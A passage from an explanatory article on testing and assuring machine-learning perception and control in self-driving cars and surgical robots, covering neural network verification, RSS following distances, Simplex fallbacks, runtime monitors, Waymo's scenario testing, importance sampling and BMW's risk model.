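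No single test is sufficient. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reported in 2023 that the industry had not agreed which methods were sufficient. Skoglund and colleagues suggest combining statistical tests with added noise, expert-designed cases and searches that use the model's structure to find likely errors.

### Recognising anatomy

A surgical robot that recognises vessels or instruments needs the same kinds of test, but its images come from far fewer independent cases. If a team has 100,000 video frames from 20 operations and assigns them to the training and test sets at random, almost identical frames from the same patient will end up in both, and the score will be a poor measure of how well the model works on new patients. The team should put all of a patient's frames in the same set.

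The dataset contains only 20 patients. If one patient in ten has scarring that changes the appearance of the tissue, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 has it. Adding more frames from the same operations would not reduce that chance. A different hospital may also use a different camera or lighting, so testing there is a stronger check than testing on more patients from the first hospital.

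Average overlap can be as misleading in surgery as on the road. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of an artery's pixels. The robot may be able to allow for the missing 5% with a safety margin if they form a thin line around the edge, but if they make up a whole side branch, the needle could go through it.

Paterson and colleagues report a related problem with software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team identified a hazard it had not considered at the design stage, in which the software correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. A test that recorded only whether the diagnosis was right would have counted these cases as successes. The team revisited its hazard analysis because of this discovery.

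### One network from sensors to steering

All these tests require a perception component whose output engineers can examine. Training an end-to-end system as a whole can make its perception more useful for driving, because the network learns which details affect the plan. But if the network never produces a list of objects, engineers have no output to check against a requirement such as detecting stop signs within 80 metres.

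Many newer systems therefore keep some intermediate outputs. SparseDrive, for example, learns detection, mapping, prediction and planning together, and its training loss adds up the errors in each task. Liao and colleagues added a term to the detection loss that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs.

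The standard detection score got slightly worse, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A requirement to keep that score above 52% would have ruled out the model with fewer collisions. In an end-to-end system, the planner may also use information that does not appear in the detected boxes, so a detection error can occur without an unsafe plan, and vice versa.

Testing the final path avoids this problem but creates others. There may be several safe ways to pass a parked van, so distance from a human driver's path is a poor measure of safety. Recorded data also show only what happened after the original driver's choice, so if the network brakes earlier than the original driver did, there is no record of how the car behind would have responded. SparseDrive's collision rates have this limitation because the test places planned paths into recorded traffic that does not react.

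Gathering enough evidence is also difficult. BMW's engineers could replace two million staged encounters with a few thousand because they could test three sensor channels separately and combine the results. A single network has no separate failure rates to multiply, so its developers must either test the complete system many more times or add an independent channel that can stop the car when the network is wrong.

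## Proofs and runtime safeguards

An independent channel for stopping the car can limit the harm from the learned component's mistakes, but it does not make the component more accurate. Varshney and Alemzadeh count such a channel as "safe fail", one of the four strategies they took from Möller and Hansson.

| Strategy | Traditional example | Example with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen | A stitching robot plans its needle path in a form that people can inspect |
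| Safety reserves | A beam that can carry twice its expected load | Planners choose a setup for an operation that still works if some of their assumptions are slightly wrong |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A self-driving car switches to a backup system when its software is not confident |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and training | Engineers simulate sensor noise and mistaken commands before a surgical robot treats patients |

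Developers can build a safety reserve into training. Let θ stand for conditions they cannot predict, such as the weather. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model *h* in those conditions, and R*(θ) is the lowest expected loss any model could achieve. In robust training, developers look for the *h* that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) / R*(θ) over all θ.

Suppose the best possible miss rates are 1% in clear weather and 4% in fog. A detector with rates of 1.1% and 10% has a miss rate at most 2.5 times the best possible, while one with rates of 1.5% and 5% has a miss rate at most 1.5 times the best possible. Robust training that minimizes this worst-case ratio therefore selects the second detector, even though it is less accurate in clear weather.

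### What a proof about a neural network covers

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification covers every input in a defined region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to be proved as

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Here *f* is the network, *X* is the region of inputs and ψ is the required property of the output. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output violates ψ. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

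Researchers most often study local robustness. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a stop sign. A proof might establish that the answer stays the same when each pixel independently gets brighter or darker by up to 1/255 of the full range. The proof would not cover another photograph of the same sign taken a second later.

Most leading verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead of testing individual inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them to get z. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so simple interval arithmetic puts z between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier using simple interval arithmetic therefore could not prove the true claim that z stays below 3.

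Better methods track how the intermediate values depend on the inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. For networks with the common ReLU activation, verification is NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### How large the verified networks are

Verifiers can now handle some large networks, but usually for very small changes to the input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 tools attempted in July 2026. They include:

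| Network | Parameters | Inputs that a proof would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft's state |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres, or turns of about 0.00025 degrees |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 values in the image |

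The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This success rate does not carry over to the networks in cars, because the competition's problems had to fit within its time limits. The object detector it used, for example, was a cut-down version of YOLO that took images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. One of the competition's networks classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% of them robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proved robust.

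Memory also limits the size of these networks. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, the weights of a single very wide layer take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any of its own calculations. Dividing the weights of wide networks between two processors cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the competition, one verifier, NeuralSAT, returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that other software can check.

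### Why "this is a pedestrian" resists formal statement

The aircraft network is well suited to proof because its inputs are physical quantities that engineers can write rules about. A camera image, however, has no variable for "pedestrian". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers some possible definitions. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but this definition leaves out people in wheelchairs. A pedestrian is almost certainly less than eight feet tall, but this is also true of other objects, such as litter bins.

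Even the first definition leaves a difficulty, because someone would still have to define legs and torsos in terms of pixels. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could extract the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already have solved the perception problem. It proposes including a simulator in the proof, because the simulator's settings specify where each pedestrian is. Engineers would need a formal description of how the simulator draws its images, and the result would apply to simulated pedestrians.

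In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) faced this problem with an Audi network that computes the next point for a car to steer towards. They trained an additional component to recognise the relevant property of the input, which gave them something to verify but made the proof depend on that learned component as well.

Partial requirements are easier to state. For example, moving a picture of a pedestrian one pixel to the right should not change the classification. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* suggests that each new object should receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. A system that consistently labelled a pedestrian as a statue would meet both requirements, so these rules can catch unstable perception but not every wrong answer.

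### Deriving a safe following distance

Engineers can avoid the definition problem by proving properties of the car's motion. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a set of rules for keeping safe distances and responding when another road user comes too close. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one.

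*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) derives the minimum safe following distance from a worst case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 40 metres.

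1. During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres, and its speed rises to 21 metres per second.
2. A car braking from speed *v* at rate *b* travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car needs another 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
3. The front car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap must make up the difference, which is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

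In symbols, where *r* is the rear car, *f* the front car, ρ the response time and *a* the acceleration:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Although the proof is short, the original derivation contained a small error, which an engineer pointed out on LinkedIn and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) fixed.

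At this speed, the two-second rule taught to human drivers also gives 40 metres. At 30 metres per second, RSS requires 79 metres and the two-second rule only 60. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that two cars approaching each other on a narrow road may both accelerate during the response time. If both then brake at 4 m/s² from the speeds in the example, they need about 131 metres.

When the gap falls below the minimum, Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* has the car brake until it has restored the distance or come to a stop. The minimum depends heavily on the braking rates that engineers assume. If they assume that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the minimum drops from 40 metres to 13. Cautious values protect against weak brakes, but they leave gaps that other drivers will move into.

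### When an assumption is false

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The table shows what happens if the rear car starts with exactly the minimum gap of 40.4 metres and one assumption is wrong.

| What differs from the assumptions | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| On a wet road, the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 38 km/h |
| The car ahead hits a lorry and stops dead | 51 km/h |
| The rear car responds after 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5 | 58 km/h |

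A perception failure can be worse, because if the software never detects the car ahead, it has no gap to compare with the minimum, and the rule does not make it brake at all. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recorded drive in which a detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames. The braking needed to avoid the vehicle reached 10 m/s², the highest value on the paper's scale. A gentle lane change would also have avoided it, but only if the car had detected it.

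*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for cyber-physical systems, found that safety guarantees specify far more about their models of the system than about perception. It warns that leaving assumptions about perception unstated makes guarantees more likely to fail when conditions change.

One remedy is to set a limit on how wrong perception may be and plan for the worst case within it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls this limit a perception contract. Its method finds the states that the contract allows for a given perception output, then chooses a control action suited to a risky one. For example, if a measured gap may be wrong by up to two metres, the car should act as if the gap were two metres shorter. The paper proves that the corrected system stays within a safe set of states if perception meets its contract. Engineers still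 need test data to show that it does, and failing to detect a car would break a two-metre contract.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

Engineers can verify a simpler controller that takes over from a learned one, instead of proving that the learned controller is safe. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) divides this design, called the Simplex architecture, into three parts. The high-performance controller normally drives. The safe controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. A decision module, which they also verify, monitors the car's state and switches to the safe controller if the car is about to leave the conditions in which that controller can keep it safe.

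The system has to switch to the backup controller early. In the example above, the car needs about 65 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, so even a perfect backup controller can't prevent a collision if it takes over at 50 metres. Some designs return control to the learned controller once the danger has passed, which makes switching early less disruptive.

A backup controller does not help if it relies on the same faulty perception as the main controller. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore backs up the learned detector with an older method that finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements. The backup does not identify objects, because the car can avoid them without that information. It processed about 170,000 lidar points in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core.

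Bansal and colleagues can state which obstacles the method will detect. In their simplified version of the rule, an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is detectable if y ≥ ax + b, where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. Suppose *a* is 1 centimetre per metre and *b* is 10 centimetres. The backup can then detect an obstacle 50 centimetres tall from up to 40 metres away. A car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 kilometres an hour) can stop within that distance if it responds in 0.5 seconds without accelerating and then brakes at 4 m/s². The guarantee holds only if the car stays below that speed.

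This guarantee is more useful than local robustness because it concerns a physical obstacle. But it does not cover smaller objects, delayed messages between computers, or conditions outside the limits of the lidar analysis. Bansal and colleagues tested the detection method on real sensor data but the complete safeguard only in simulation, with faults they introduced themselves.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

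A decision module also needs some way to tell when perception has gone wrong, but during a drive it has no correct answer to check against. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes four substitutes: a second source of perception, knowledge of what is physically possible, consistency over time, and signals inside the network.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs often record which neurons are active during training and raise an alarm when a new image produces a very different pattern. Others measure how far the new input lies from the training examples. Rueß and Burton point out that, by this distance measure, an input identical to a training example counts as perfectly familiar even if the network gets that example wrong. Conversely, a pedestrian in an unusual coat may trigger an alarm even though the network has recognised the person.

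*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor based mainly on consistency over time. A pedestrian detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times without any sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (94%). In one of them, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

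In the two cases that the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no true pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the pedestrians' actual positions, but a car on the road cannot. With only 31 failures, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

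False alarms also matter, because needless braking can cause a crash. The monitor raised none in 100 ordinary drives, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% per drive. If each drive represented one minute on the road, that upper limit would mean about two false alarms an hour.

### When stopping is dangerous

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe system stops. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that can continue the task. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, for example by slowing down and leaving a larger gap. A car that can still detect its surroundings well enough to reach the next lay-by may be safer continuing slowly than stopping at once.

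How hard a self-driving car brakes affects the traffic behind it. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a driver follows 30 metres behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs a gap of about 38 metres and will hit it. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the driver stops with more than 16 metres to spare. Gentle braking is therefore the better response to a doubtful sensor reading, but the car should still brake hard for a pedestrian ten metres ahead.

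A self-driving car can remain a hazard after it stops. It may be just beyond a bend, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, or it may block an ambulance. Moving to the roadside avoids some of these dangers but requires working perception. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. A fallback plan therefore has to specify where the car may stop and which sensors it needs to get there.

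### Limits on a surgical instrument

Surgical robots can also have safeguards that do not depend on learning. Force, speed and position are numbers, so engineers can write limits on them as ordinary code and verify that code separately from the software that plans each stitch.

A speed limit restricts how far an instrument travels before it stops. If the robot takes 50 milliseconds to detect a problem and halt, an instrument moving at 20 millimetres per second travels one millimetre, and one moving at 100 millimetres per second travels five. A force limit halts the instrument or lets it give way when it pushes too hard. This helps if a blunt instrument presses on the bowel, but it may not stop a sharp needle, which can pass through a vessel wall with very little force.

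A forbidden region is a volume that the instrument may not enter, such as the space around an artery. The controller compares each commanded position with the region's boundary and blocks any movement that would cross it. The boundary must allow for every source of error. If the instrument needs one millimetre to stop, the camera may misplace the artery by one millimetre, and breathing may shift it by two, then the boundary must be at least four millimetres from the artery. When learned software locates the artery, the boundary has the same weakness as RSS, because the controller cannot protect an artery that the software has missed.

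Developers could also train a monitor to recognise unsafe instrument movements. Its usefulness would depend on the number of false alarms as well as its detection rate. Suppose an operation involves 1,000 movements, two of which are unsafe, and the monitor catches 90% of unsafe movements but flags 1% of safe ones. It would catch 1.8 unsafe movements per operation on average and raise about ten false alarms. If every alarm froze the robot, the surgical team might soon switch the monitor off.

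How early a warning comes determines whether the surgeon can respond to it. A surgeon who needs one second to react cannot use a warning that comes 0.3 seconds before the needle reaches a vessel, so the robot would have to stop by itself. With two seconds' warning, the surgeon could take over before the needle stops.

Handing control back to the surgeon needs its own safeguards. While the robot works alone, the positions of the surgeon's hand controls and the instrument may stop matching. If the robot reconnected them in that state, the instrument could jump. The robot has to align them first or treat their current positions as a new starting point. The surgeon also has to know whether they or the robot is in control.

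### A stopped car and a stopped instrument

A stopped car has no kinetic energy, so most of the remaining risk comes from other traffic. A surgical instrument stopped inside a patient, however, is still touching tissue that moves. If a robot holds a needle rigidly while the patient breathes, the needle can tear the surrounding tissue. Letting the arm go slack would reduce that danger, but if the arm is clamping a bleeding vessel, it must keep its grip.

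The safe response depends on the stage the robot has reached. Before the needle enters the tissue, the robot can withdraw. Halfway through a stitch, pulling straight back may cause more damage than holding still or following the tissue's movement until the surgeon takes over. Engineers have to define a fallback for each stage and test the change from one to the next, since a monitor that misidentifies the stage could trigger the wrong fallback.

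A driverless car may have to wait for help, but it can often do so safely at the roadside. A surgical robot has a team beside it, but the patient may be bleeding, so the team needs a way to release the instruments by hand, even without power, and tools ready to continue the operation without the robot.

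## Simulated and staged driving tests

A self-driving car's fallback plan and the driving that leads up to it both need testing before anyone relies on them. Waiting for a child to run out from behind a parked van on a public road would be slow and dangerous, so developers stage such events on closed tracks or simulate them. Waymo (2020) described simulation, closed-course tests and public-road tests as complementary. In a new area, its cars first drove with a person at the wheel, then by themselves with a trained operator on board, and finally with no operator on board.

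### Building a library of scenarios

Scenarios come from crash records, driving logs and lists drawn up by experts. Crash records show how people get hurt, but police reports contain little about how the vehicles moved beforehand. Driving logs contain exact speeds and distances but very few crashes. Experts can add situations missing from both. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that link separate databases, because no single organisation has collected enough scenarios to cover every condition in which a car may drive.

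*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of such a library from a driverless service. Waymo's engineers built the library by combining types of road user, starting and ending positions, traffic signals, road features and manoeuvres. They removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They then checked the list against crash databases and video of crashes and near misses.

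Next, the engineers chose which details to vary. If a car pulls out of a driveway, it matters whether parked vehicles hide it and whether the self-driving car has room to swerve. It hardly matters whether the road has three lanes or five, because the conflict happens in the lane nearest the driveway. Leaving out unimportant details keeps the library small enough to run within weeks of a new software version.

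Most of the scenarios began on a test track, where real sensors recorded staged encounters. Engineers replayed the recordings to new software and could change the other vehicle's speed or position to make a collision more likely, so the test drivers could keep a safe distance even when the simulated encounter was a near miss. Engineers used mannequins where staging an encounter with people was too risky. They simulated the sensor data as well for scenarios that involved high speeds or light rail vehicles, which the track did not have.

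The scenarios a test library needs depend on where the cars will drive. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its cars recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in the suburbs. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

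### Waymo's attentive reference driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover conflicts that someone else starts, for example by running a red light. The company compares its car with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk, drowsy or distracted, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real person drives so consistently.

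The reference driver's response time depends on how quickly the surprise develops:

response time = base time + slope × time over which the surprise develops

Suppose the base time is 0.3 seconds and the slope is 0.8. The driver then responds after 0.7 seconds to a hazard that develops in half a second, and after 1.9 seconds to one that takes two seconds. Waymo fitted the model to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road. It uses a shorter base time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests stricter. The simulation also tests braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a human driver would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

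To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. An impact with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious injury event if an injury model gives at least a 10% chance of serious injury. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles and 1.5% for child pedestrians. The car must pass in each group of similar conflicts, in all conflicts with vehicles combined, and in all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined, so good results when other vehicles cut in cannot make up for poor results with cyclists.

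A library full of easy scenarios would let almost any car match the reference driver. To test each group of scenarios, Waymo's engineers make the reference driver react faster and slower, and check whether its failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. If it does not, they add scenarios to the group. This check uses only the reference driver's results, so it cannot favour the car.

The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the car passed. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the scores for each group, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed. A car can also pass a group while doing worse than the reference driver in some of its scenarios. Suppose the reference driver crashes in 40 of a group's 400 scenarios. A car that crashes in 39 would pass on collisions, even if 15 of those crashes were in scenarios where the reference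 driver avoided one.

These tests do not weight scenarios by how often they occur in traffic, so the result is not a crash rate either. They also omit sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

Waymo used road testing to check the library. It reviewed 419 simulations of what might have happened if a test driver had not taken over, all of which ended in a collision after another road user started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of these collisions (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues emphasise that the library already covered most of the events, but a quarter is a large share to miss after years of collecting scenarios. Developers therefore cannot rely on a library without comparing it with what happens on the road.

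### Replaying fatal crashes

In a 2021 study, Waymo also tested its software on fatal crashes from a ten-year period in its service area in Chandler, Arizona. Engineers reconstructed each crash and replaced one of the human drivers with the simulated car. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that the car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

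The perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. A car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not start a crash that began with someone running a light or drifting out of lane. The second role is a better test of collision avoidance, and in 2022 Scanlon and colleagues compared the car with the reference driver in 16 such conflicts:

| | Waymo's car | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
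| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Both drivers entered each conflict at the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison isolates the emergency response. The difference was only two collisions. If the car prevented the same ten collisions as the reference driver and two more, two equally good drivers would produce a result this favourable to Waymo a quarter of the time. Tests based on crashes caused by human drivers also cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, such as braking for a shadow.

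These results describe software from 2021 and 2022 and do not apply to later versions. The service evaluated for San Francisco and Phoenix used streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles an hour, so its results do not apply to faster roads either. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) continues research on the human benchmark by modeling how drivers avoid collisions. Waymo employed four of its contributors and funded part of the research. A company that helps develop the standard for its own car may unintentionally choose a lenient one, so a regulator would want independent researchers to check the model against data from other drivers.

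### Importance sampling

A library of scenarios shows how a car copes with chosen conflicts. To estimate a crash rate, engineers can simulate ordinary traffic, but nearly all of the computing time then goes on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × [C(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + C(xₙ) × p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

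Here *x* is one simulated drive, and C(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The probability of that drive is *p* in real traffic and *q* in the altered simulation. Each crash therefore counts for less if the simulation made it more common than it is in real traffic.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one drive in 10,000, and the car crashes in one in ten of those. The true crash rate is one in 100,000 drives. Engineers now make the cut-in happen in half of all simulated drives, so each drive with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 drives they see about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, and the estimate is

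50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

This is the correct rate. Ordinary simulation would need about five million drives to produce 50 crashes.

The method can go wrong if engineers misjudge which situations are dangerous. A drive without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, because the simulation made such drives half as common as they really are. If the car crashed in one of these drives, the estimate would jump about 200-fold, to 0.002, and engineers would need many more simulations to learn whether that crash was a fluke. If the altered simulation leaves out a type of crash, weighting can't correct for the omission. The estimate also depends on *p*, so if cut-ins are really twice as common as the engineers assume, the part of the crash rate due to cut-ins is also twice as high as estimated.

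When drives are long and traffic is busy, a few drives can dominate the estimate. The weight of a drive is the product of a ratio for every altered manoeuvre, so the weights vary widely when there are hundreds of these. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this by altering only a few vehicles at a few critical moments. All other manoeuvres keep their natural probabilities, so their ratios are 1. This suits road traffic because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. In the US in 2018, 91.5% of fatal traffic-crash injuries occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

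### Concentrating on dangerous moments

Testers still have to decide which vehicle should do what, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make these choices. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives scores, and rewarded choices that made the crash estimate more precise.

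Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task, where the goal was to make the car crash as often as possible, because almost all the training data was uneventful. The researchers therefore removed the moments when no crash was close and joined the remaining ones. For that task, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network began to learn.

They then counted how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

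| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

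In the track tests, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. A computer matched the positions of the real and virtual vehicles so that the car could brake or swerve for the virtual ones. The figures for ordinary traffic in those rows are estimates, because 25 million track tests would be too many to run.

The speed-up does not make the simulated traffic more realistic. In the simulations, the researchers checked the faster method against ordinary simulation based on the same driving data, so the two could agree perfectly and both misrepresent real traffic. The tests mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so they do not show that the method would be equally fast at estimating crashes caused by glare or fog.

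Feng and colleagues suggest the approach could also help test medical robots. A surgical version would need data on how often tissue tears, bleeds or shifts in particular ways.

### Searching for failures

Some tests are meant only to find crashes, not to estimate how often they happen. In the crash-seeking task, Feng and colleagues let their network control the eight vehicles nearest to the self-driving car and rewarded the network for each crash. In one case, the car avoided a vehicle cutting in but swerved into another beside it. In another, three vehicles boxed the car in. A developer could use the first case to improve how the car checks the next lane before swerving.

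The number of failures a search finds does not measure how likely the car is to crash, because the search deliberately chooses dangerous situations and may find the same weakness repeatedly. Suppose one search finds 200 crashes, all versions of the three-vehicle trap, which might occur once in a billion miles. Another finds a single crash, caused by low sun at a junction the fleet crosses every evening. The second result is far more urgent. Running the first search for twice as long might produce 400 crashes, but the car would be no more dangerous.

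In Feng and colleagues' trained traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary simulated traffic. The raw rate therefore overstates the ordinary rate by a factor of about 20,000. The researchers could correct for this because they knew *p* and *q* for every manoeuvre. Without a record of both values, the crashes found by a search can't be converted into a rate.

A search that finds no crashes is also hard to interpret, since it may have missed the scenarios in which the car would crash. Some of the crashes it does find may be unavoidable, so engineers need something like Waymo's reference driver to judge which ones the car should have avoided. Kusano and colleagues object that if each software version faces different scenarios, engineers cannot easily tell whether the new version is better. Waymo therefore keeps a fixed library of scenarios for comparing versions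 and uses other simulations to look for unknown failures.

### BMW's risk calculation

BMW's framework for its first Level 3 system combines chosen scenarios with an estimate of risk. Werling and colleagues begin with a limit for the whole car:

safety factor × injury rate with the system < injury rate of human drivers

The safety factor is greater than 1, and the car has to meet the limit for three levels of injury: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. In the paper's example, human drivers in motorway traffic jams cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 150 per billion hours before the safety factor is applied. The calculation leaves out crashes that other people cause and the system cannot prevent, so the comparison is fair only if the human figures leave them out too.

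For each hazard scenario, engineers list what is uncertain about the car and measure it. When a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, for example, the main uncertainty is how far away each sensor detects it. The engineers stage the encounter many times on a track and fit an equation that relates this distance to conditions such as the car's speed. In their example, the equation accounts for about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of one sensor's detection distance, and the simulation treats the rest as random.

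A stochastic simulation then draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates what would happen. If braking starts at distance *d* from the obstacle, a car with initial speed *v* and braking rate *b* hits it at

impact speed = √(v² − 2bd)

If the value under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It brakes when two of its three sensors have detected the obstacle. If the second detection comes at 25 metres, the car stops just in time. If it comes at 18 metres, the car covers 5 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 35 kilometres an hour. A model based on accident data converts the impact speed into a probability of injury, and the computer averages the results over many random draws.

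In the published example, 100,000 draws give 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1,120 per billion hours, more than seven times the limit for the whole car. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 900 to 1,340, but it covers only the error from using a finite number of draws, not mistakes in the model.

The engineers then use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs contribute most to the risk. The car's speed matters most, because at higher speeds the sensors in the example detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to stop. More precise control of the car would make little difference. Lowering the top speed would make the system much less useful, and reducing the delay that filters out false detections would cause more needless braking. In the fleet data, vehicles block the lane in this way when the next lane is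 congested, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it.

Werling and colleagues warn that they chose their examples for clarity and that the numbers in particular are not realistic. The sevenfold excess is therefore not evidence about the car that BMW sells. The example shows how a simulation can lead to a design change, but outsiders would need the actual measurements to judge the system's safety.

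### How closely simulation matches the road

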